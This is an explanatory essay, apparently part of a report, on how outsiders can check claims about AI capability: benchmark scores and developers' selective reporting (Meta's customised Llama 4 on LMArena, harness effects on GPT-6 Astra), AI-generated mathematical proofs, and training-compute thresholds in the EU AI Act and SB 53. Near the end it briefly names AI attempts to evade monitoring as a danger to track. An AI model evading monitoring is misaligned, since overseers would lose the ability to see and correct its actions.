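Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and pointed to a high ranking on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors ask a question and vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed models. A version of Llama 4 Maverick came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users then noticed that the Maverick they could download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked version.

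Meta had entered a different model, which it labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and described as "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta did not warn readers that the ranking belonged to a model they could not get. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and promised to change its policies and test the public version. AI News reported that the public version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly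 boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

This check was more conclusive than the one on o3. Meta had released Maverick's weights, so LMArena could enter the public version in the same contest, and the main difference was the model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published the same month, argued that the problem extended well beyond one entry. It found that LMArena let a handful of developers test several model versions privately and withdraw scores they did not like. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

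Picking the best of 27 scores exaggerates a model's ability even if nobody cheats. If all 27 versions are equally good, and luck in the voting gives each score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Readers who see only the winning score cannot correct for this because they do not know how many versions were tested. Scoring the winning version again using only new votes would remove this bias.

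Re-runs would not remove a second advantage, which is access to more of the arena's data. A developer with many examples of what voters ask and like can train a model to please them, and the model will still please them in a re-run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, and that even limited extra data could improve a model's result on ArenaHard, a set of arena-style questions, by up to 112% in relative terms.

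Private testing can reasonably be defended because developers need to learn which version people prefer, and nobody is misled if the company releases the version it tested. LMArena also requires publicly released models on its leaderboard to stay available on the site for at least two weeks so that the community can try them, which makes it harder to swap one model for another. But this rule does not show voters how many versions a developer tried and dropped.

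### Re-runs of newer models

On simple tests, outsiders usually get scores close to the ones developers publish. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with its own result. Every gap was under three points, and two of the published scores were lower than Epoch AI's. Even Llama 4 Maverick scored 67%, close to the 69.8% Meta had reported. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few questions, the comparison could easily miss a published score that was four or five points too high.

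Gaps between scores grow on long tasks that require tools. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

A much larger gap appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

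| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize confirmed OpenAI's score and also obtained one 37 points lower. That gap is more than twice as large as the one for o3, but it is much easier to explain because both scores came from the same model and games. Both scores are accurate, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the features that produced the higher one.

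The comparison with older models was less sound. Many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. OpenAI mentioned the harness in a footnote to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

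Other numbers in that announcement changed after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate of hallucination (making things up) on an internal OpenAI test had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These FrontierMath scores are for the hardest tier, which has 41 private problems, so they correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

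In a case similar to o3's, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of hacking skills from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The page now lists 5.5% again. Outsiders cannot re-run OpenAI's hallucination test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Forlini that OpenAI had not even disclosed how many questions it contained.

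### Secret questions

Evaluators keep questions secret to prevent contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports leading scores only on puzzle sets that it keeps partly or wholly private. OpenAI's results for Astra suggest how much contamination can raise scores. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

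The drawback of a private test is that the public cannot check it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. All scores rose, though Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the rankings stayed broadly similar.

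Some of the problems used for both of o3's scores were therefore probably faulty, and re-running the test could not have revealed this. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the point every time, and the two scores agree. Finding the mistakes required reviewing the questions themselves, which few outsiders could have done because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the remaining 338.

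Withholding some of a benchmark's problems from a developer can help detect contamination. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's original hardest tier, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, and that five of those eight were withheld problems. The model therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI could access. The numbers are small, but they show no sign that access helped.

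Testing a model can expose the benchmark questions, because they pass through the computers of whoever runs the model. Epoch AI therefore tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through a separate hosting company. The company's service failed so often that Epoch AI used only a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers, which made the score less precise.

### From a score to an ability

Even if the questions are sound and a re-run gives the same score, a test may not measure the ability people have in mind. FrontierMath problems must have answers that a computer can mark, such as a whole number or a matrix. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that this makes the problems unlike much of mathematics, and a model can sometimes reach the right number without being able to prove it is right. LMArena measures which answers visitors like, and the Maverick episode suggests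 that a chatty style can win votes without better reasoning. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

One way to test the inference is to check whether different measures of an ability agree, and Astra's agree only in part. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's under the same conditions, but both models scored about 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, cautions that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. The evidence is more consistent in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It also helped prove, in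 a result that can be accepted without any benchmark, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the previous best bound was 240.

### The five checks

Outsiders can test a score if the developer names the model, the effort, the harness and the questions. ARC Prize's table for Astra gives all four. Chen's claim of "over 25%" did not, so an outsider who got 10% could not tell whether that result contradicted it.

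Access to the evidence depends on the test. Anyone can download GPQA Diamond and run it for the price of access to the model. FrontierMath has 12 public problems, and the public must trust Epoch AI about the rest. Epoch AI's contract also forbade it to share the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission, so another third party would need OpenAI's consent to see them, and a regulator would need either that consent or a legal power to demand them.

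Anyone with the answers and the marking rules can easily recompute a model's score. Outsiders need no special access to dispute what the score implies about the model's ability, because that inference rests on argument.

Re-running a benchmark is weakest at confirming which model was tested and whether the developer disclosed all its results. A checker who downloads a model's weights knows which model is under test, but a customer who queries one over the internet relies on the company's label (a later section describes cryptographic ways to prove a model's identity). Completeness is even harder to check, because no number of re-runs will uncover 26 discarded versions or an unflattering result at another setting. That would take access to the developer's records. When ARC Prize announced its programme for certifying scores, it said it had recruited academics to audit its testing, but they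 don't audit the developers.

Members of the public can report whatever they find. Third parties can usually publish scores too. For example, xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, and Epoch AI kept the right to publish the result regardless. Third parties may be less free to discuss their own arrangements. Epoch AI could publish any model's FrontierMath score, but when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not yet have OpenAI's permission to tell readers who had paid for it.

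## Mathematical results that anyone can check

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the AI model that wrote it. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a benchmark score means little until people know which model achieved it and under what conditions. Contamination is also less of a concern if the problem was open, because there was no existing answer for the model to memorise. However, outsiders cannot tell from a proof how the model produced it.

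### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both companies posted the solutions, so anyone with Olympiad-level training can check them.

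The companies had their answers marked differently. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each proof independently and then agree on a score, according to a statement that Willison reproduces. The Olympiad does not publish its mark schemes, as Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed online before the contest, so OpenAI's markers could not be sure of giving part marks as the coordinators would. This uncertainty hardly mattered, because both scores came from five complete solutions and no marks on the sixth problem.

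In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's problem-setters and graders objected to companies' claims that their results were "officially graded", arguing that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from grading through channels that everyone responsible has endorsed. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points, but according to the company's announcement, the review did not cover its system, processes or underlying model. Dolinar also said, as quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, that the organisation could not validate how much computing the models used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

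Small amounts of help can matter a lot in such a contest. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* asks whether the companies had posted their exact prompts, and gives the example of a prompt for problem 4 that happened to contain the number 6, which the author would call cheating. Google DeepMind disclosed that it gave Gemini good solutions to mathematics problems and general tips on Olympiad questions. Emily Riehl, a mathematician, writes in the Scientific American article that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best paper.

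Even with all of this settled, the medals would have been weak evidence of new abilities. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the five solved problems required only abilities that existing models had already demonstrated.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Erdős noticed that a finer grid does better. With a spacing of 1/5, a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at that distance instead of four.

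With the best spacing, the number of pairs grows as $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that it does so for every arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of richer number systems, each of which forms a grid in a space of higher dimension, and projected a bounded piece of that grid onto the plane. If the piece in dimension *f* contains about $A^f$ points, and each has about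 $B^f$ neighbours one unit away, with *B* greater than 1, then there are roughly $(AB)^f$ pairs one unit apart. This is the number of points raised to the power 1 + log *B*/log *A*. The power does not depend on the dimension, so it stays the same amount above 1 as the number of points grows. In the simplest version of the construction, the exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine authors, has since raised the excess to 0.014.

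Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the original proof, wrote that he soon convinced himself it was correct. His co-author Victor Wang thought it helped that the argument fits into a few pages, since people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Readers need about a year of graduate number theory to follow the proof, which rules out nearly everyone. Even Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist and another of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. He and most other people rely on the number theorists' word. But because the proof is public, any number theorist who finds a mistake can point to it, which an ordinary attestation doesn't allow.

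### The Jacobian conjecture

Checking a result from July 2026 takes much less expertise. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put into its current form in 1939, concerns maps that use only polynomials to send one point to another. The Jacobian determinant, which anyone can calculate from the map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, points close together land in different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points anywhere land in the same place.

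Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample on X that he had found with Claude Fable 5:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

Part of the check takes only school arithmetic. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term vanishes except the *z* in the first line, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The first line gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

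The remaining step is to compute the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. This takes more algebra, but *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it with a few lines of Mathematica code. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick and explains why the map was hard to find. For a map of this degree to have a constant determinant, up to 1,329 coefficients must all cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to find the map. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

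### What a proof checker confirms

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. On the day Alpöge announced his map, others posted verifications of it in the proof assistant Lean. The next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it in another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They proved that the determinant is always −2, that the map sends three distinct points to the same point, and that the conjecture therefore fails in every dimension from three upwards.

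When a proof assistant accepts a proof, readers no longer have to follow each step, but they still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem. Ramos and colleagues define a map as invertible if some polynomial map undoes it in both directions, which is the usual meaning. If they had mistakenly required the inverse to have degree one, Isabelle would have accepted a correct proof of a much less interesting theorem. Readers should also check that the file contains no placeholders, which proof assistants allow in place of unproved steps.

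Isabelle's check does not show where the proof came from, because the program would have accepted the same file if Alpöge had found his map by hand.

### What outsiders take on trust

The nine mathematicians report that OpenAI's model generated the unit distance proof "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the write-up. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not its original output. We therefore have only OpenAI's word that no human helped with the proof. That claim is easier to believe here than it would be for the Olympiad, because many people could have given a model the answer to a contest problem, but nobody was known to have solved this one.

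Alpöge's announcement is harder to interpret because it doesn't make clear whether Fable found the map after one request or an expert guided it through many. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and his "other close friend fable" for working on it during the World Cup final. Success after one request would show that the model can do such work for almost anyone, while success under expert guidance would show only that it can do so for a professional mathematician.

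The number of failed attempts is usually unknown as well. OpenAI tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say in the announcement how many. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that the internal model succeeded only half the time even with the largest token allowance. That rate applies to a problem OpenAI already knew the model could solve. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) is more informative because the company ran a model on all ten problems of a research-level challenge and released its attempts, so readers know how many problems it tried.

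Hidden failures matter less here than on a leaderboard. Picking the best of 27 ratings inflates the result, but a correct proof is correct however many wrong ones came before it. The failures matter more if a model writes a thousand plausible proofs and only an expert can pick out the sound one, because the expert has then done part of the work. For the Jacobian map, a few lines of code could have separated a correct answer from the wrong ones.

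### One success and many failures

One verified success shows that a model could do the task with the help and computing it had, but no number of failures shows that it cannot. Gowers asked how anyone could now demonstrate that AI lacks some mathematical ability that people have. He expected that anyone could show, at most, that people still do certain things more efficiently.

Evaluators can at least put a limit on how often a model succeeds. The earlier calculation for 30 failed attempts works for any number *n* of independent attempts with the same chance *p* of success. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the probability of *n* straight failures falls to 5%:

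$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 50 attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/50, or 6%, at 95% confidence (the exact figure is 5.8%). Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose evaluators had given OpenAI's model so few tokens that it solved the unit distance problem in only 1% of attempts. They would have had a 61% chance of seeing 50 straight failures, in which case they would have correctly reported a limit of 6% for that allowance. With the largest allowance, the same model succeeds half the time. Running more trials at the small allowance lowers 3/*n* but doesn't show how the model performs with more tokens. The attempts may also not be independent, since a bad prompt used in all 50 would affect every one.

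Two cases support this worry. After the 2025 Olympiad, the testing site MathArena gave the problems to several publicly available models, and Riehl reports that none produced a completely correct solution. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 31% of the marks, and Gadgil's *AI for Mathematics* (2025) quotes MathArena's verdict as "Not Even Bronze". Yet *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* points out that the same model could reach gold with good enough prompts and a good enough harness. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, which was already public, could disprove Erdős's conjecture if given a small hint. A rule-out based on staff opinion, which a later section examines, may involve no trials.

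Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by roughly how long a sequence of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, adjusted for the time spent and how surprising each hint is. His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. Evaluators could report failures more informatively by giving a model hints in the same way and reporting how many it needed. A model that fails alone but succeeds after one short hint is much closer to having the ability than a model that needs ten.

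### The five checks

A theorem is highly testable because anyone who doubts it can look for an error in the proof. OpenAI's claim that its model solved the problem "autonomously" is less definite. To be testable, it would have to specify what people were allowed to do in choosing the problem, writing the prompt and selecting the output.

The public can read the Olympiad solutions, the unit distance proof and the Jacobian map for free. To check how much people helped, a third party or regulator would also need the prompts, the unedited outputs and the records of other runs.

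Number theorists and proof assistants can check that a proof establishes its theorem, but experts disagree about what the theorem implies about the model's abilities. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. OpenAI argued that the same skills would also be useful in biology and medicine, but a proof in geometry cannot confirm that.

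Identity and completeness are again the weakest points. Outsiders could not query OpenAI's internal model, and even Olympiad officials who had the solutions could not say what had produced them. After the unit distance result, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which calls on researchers to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure would help, but the public would still depend on the researchers' honesty.

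OpenAI chose which mathematicians to consult, but anyone can read the proof and publish an objection. The nine mathematicians wrote their remarks without OpenAI's direct involvement, and Wood complained in hers that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work.

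## Capability presumed from training compute

A proof or a test score records something a model has done, but some laws presume how capable a model is from its training compute, before anyone has tested it. These laws measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication. They use this measure because models trained with more operations have generally been more capable.

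### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, and that training a model that reached it then cost tens of millions of euros.

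A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, notes that developers have to reserve computing resources in advance. They can therefore usually tell before training ends whether their model will cross the threshold.

Providers may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes. Article 52 lets a provider argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The provider therefore bears the burden of proving something like a rule-out of that risk.

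The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the factors it must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary, and the text at ai-act-law.eu lists algorithmic improvements as one possible reason.

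California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Because the 10²⁶ figure is part of the definition, a developer cannot exempt a model by showing that it is weak, and the state cannot add a strong model trained with less compute. Changing the figure requires a new law. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers on redefining the law's scope, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

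### Estimating compute from outside

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. If they know something about the hardware, they multiply:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{duration}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data from one another. If outsiders know more about the model, they use

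$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case *N* counts only the active ones.

Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he used figures of 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. That gives 78 trillion training tokens and 6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

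Anthropic has confirmed neither input. Nesov's figure for the model's size depends partly on how much Anthropic profits from serving the model and how efficiently its chips run it. An error in the size also changes the estimated number of training tokens. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, a model half as large needs half as many tokens, and so a quarter of the compute.

The hardware method shows roughly how wide the error range is. Nesov thought his estimate corresponded to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and later considered 25,000. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers, and outsiders don't know which format Anthropic used. The ranges for utilisation and duration below are assumptions.

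| Input | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 chips | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Peak operations per second, per chip | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Duration | 60 days | 120 days |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The high estimate is 13 times the low one, but the four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If the errors are independent, a more likely range is 7 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶. (This adds the squares of the errors on a logarithmic scale and takes the square root.) An outsider could be fairly confident that such a model was above the European threshold but could not tell whether it was above California's.

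Published statements differ by even more. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts 10²⁶ several orders of magnitude above the current generation of models. That seems to underestimate their training compute, even for early 2025. According to a writer quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At the Commission's estimate of costs, its training compute would be near 10²⁵, about one order of magnitude below California's figure.

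A company's total spending does not establish the size of a training run either. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and cost roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That money also pays for experiments and serving customers, so one training run could be ten times larger or smaller without standing out in the total.

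### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates of training compute with a developer's own account. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same points on X. He also clarified, as backslashN notes, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

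Kaplan attributes recent gains in ability more to better algorithms than to compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and generate training data.

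Nesov responded by lowering his estimate for Opus 4. With 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of his earlier figure. The new estimate is consistent with Kaplan's statement but can't confirm it, because Nesov chose the inputs after reading the statement.

Kaplan's "most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of California's SB 53, quoted in another analysis by the California Legislature, understood it to apply only to companies that have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. One such model would therefore make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not cover the Claude models below that threshold.

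Kaplan's statement is the developer's own attestation, and no outsider has the records to check it. Anthropic has some interest in a low figure, since models below the threshold come with fewer duties. But 凤凰网 reports that the company has campaigned since June 2026 to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. That campaign makes the statement more credible, though the compute figure for any particular model is still missing.

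### How quickly a threshold ages

Ho and colleagues, who devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, also estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after *t* years is

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{25}}{6^t}$$

An ability that took 10²⁵ training operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two, a tenfold drop roughly every 15 months. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could therefore match one trained with 10²⁶ operations 15 months earlier, but SB 53 would cover only the older model.

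The rate of efficiency gains is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. After two years at that rate, training a model to the ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would still take 2.8 × 10²⁴, ten times as much as at the sixfold rate.

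But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the European threshold. They also measured ability with fairly easy benchmarks and left out reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. The slower rate may therefore understate progress in the largest models. But a small developer may also gain less from the same improvement than a large one, which is a reason not to apply a single sixfold rate to runs of every size. Either way, a threshold that nobody updates will miss more and more models of a given ability.

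Whether that is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. The European definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model that matches the leaders of two years ago may no longer count as having high-impact capabilities. If leading developers keep using more compute, the Commission could have reason to raise the threshold. But a model able to help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer because other models have overtaken it. A threshold meant to catch such models has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Kaplan's disclosure is awkward for California on either view, since some models that advanced the frontier were below its threshold.

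Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to set common limits on progress. Kaplan considers loss much more informative than total compute, but objects that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), yet scored only 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Cumulative compute includes the operations used in reinforcement learning, though it does not measure how much a model learned from them.

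### Compute as a first filter

Compute could still be useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas test results come later and depend on how well testers draw out the model's abilities. A small developer far below the threshold can also show, without paying for tests of dangerous abilities, that the rules don't apply to it.

Compute also leaves records outside the developer's control. Cloud companies send invoices, chip makers record sales, and data centres pay for electricity. An inspector can compare these records with the developer's logs to look for unreported training. This would not expose every false entry, especially if a company trained several models in the same building, but hiding a very large run would be harder than leaving a test result out of a report.

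The consequences of a mistake are also different at this stage. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but is weak, its provider has to do some unnecessary testing or persuade the Commission to exempt it. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, which is a reason to set the threshold low and to allow designation below it. Kaplan wants developers to track abilities measured after training, attempts to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to AI research. Those measures indicate danger more directly than compute does, but somebody first has to decide which models are worth that effort.

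Nesov offers a limited defence of using compute to judge capability, despite the efficiency gains. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer using those methods would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Both figures are guesses, and further improvements would lower the requirement again. The argument supports compute checks only while dangerous abilities require training runs large enough to notice.

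### The five checks

The claim "more than 10²⁵ operations" is highly testable once regulators have settled what to count. Neither law gives less weight to an 8-bit operation than to a 16-bit one, although developers can perform twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. "Most Claude models" is less definite because Kaplan did not list the models or give a figure for each. The presumption that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities can be wrong, but showing this requires evidence about the model itself.

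The public cannot see a developer's training logs, and outside estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of ten or more. To verify a compute figure, a third party would need access to records beyond the model itself, including billing records and the logs of each training run. Regulators may be able to demand these records, depending on their legal powers, which a later section covers.

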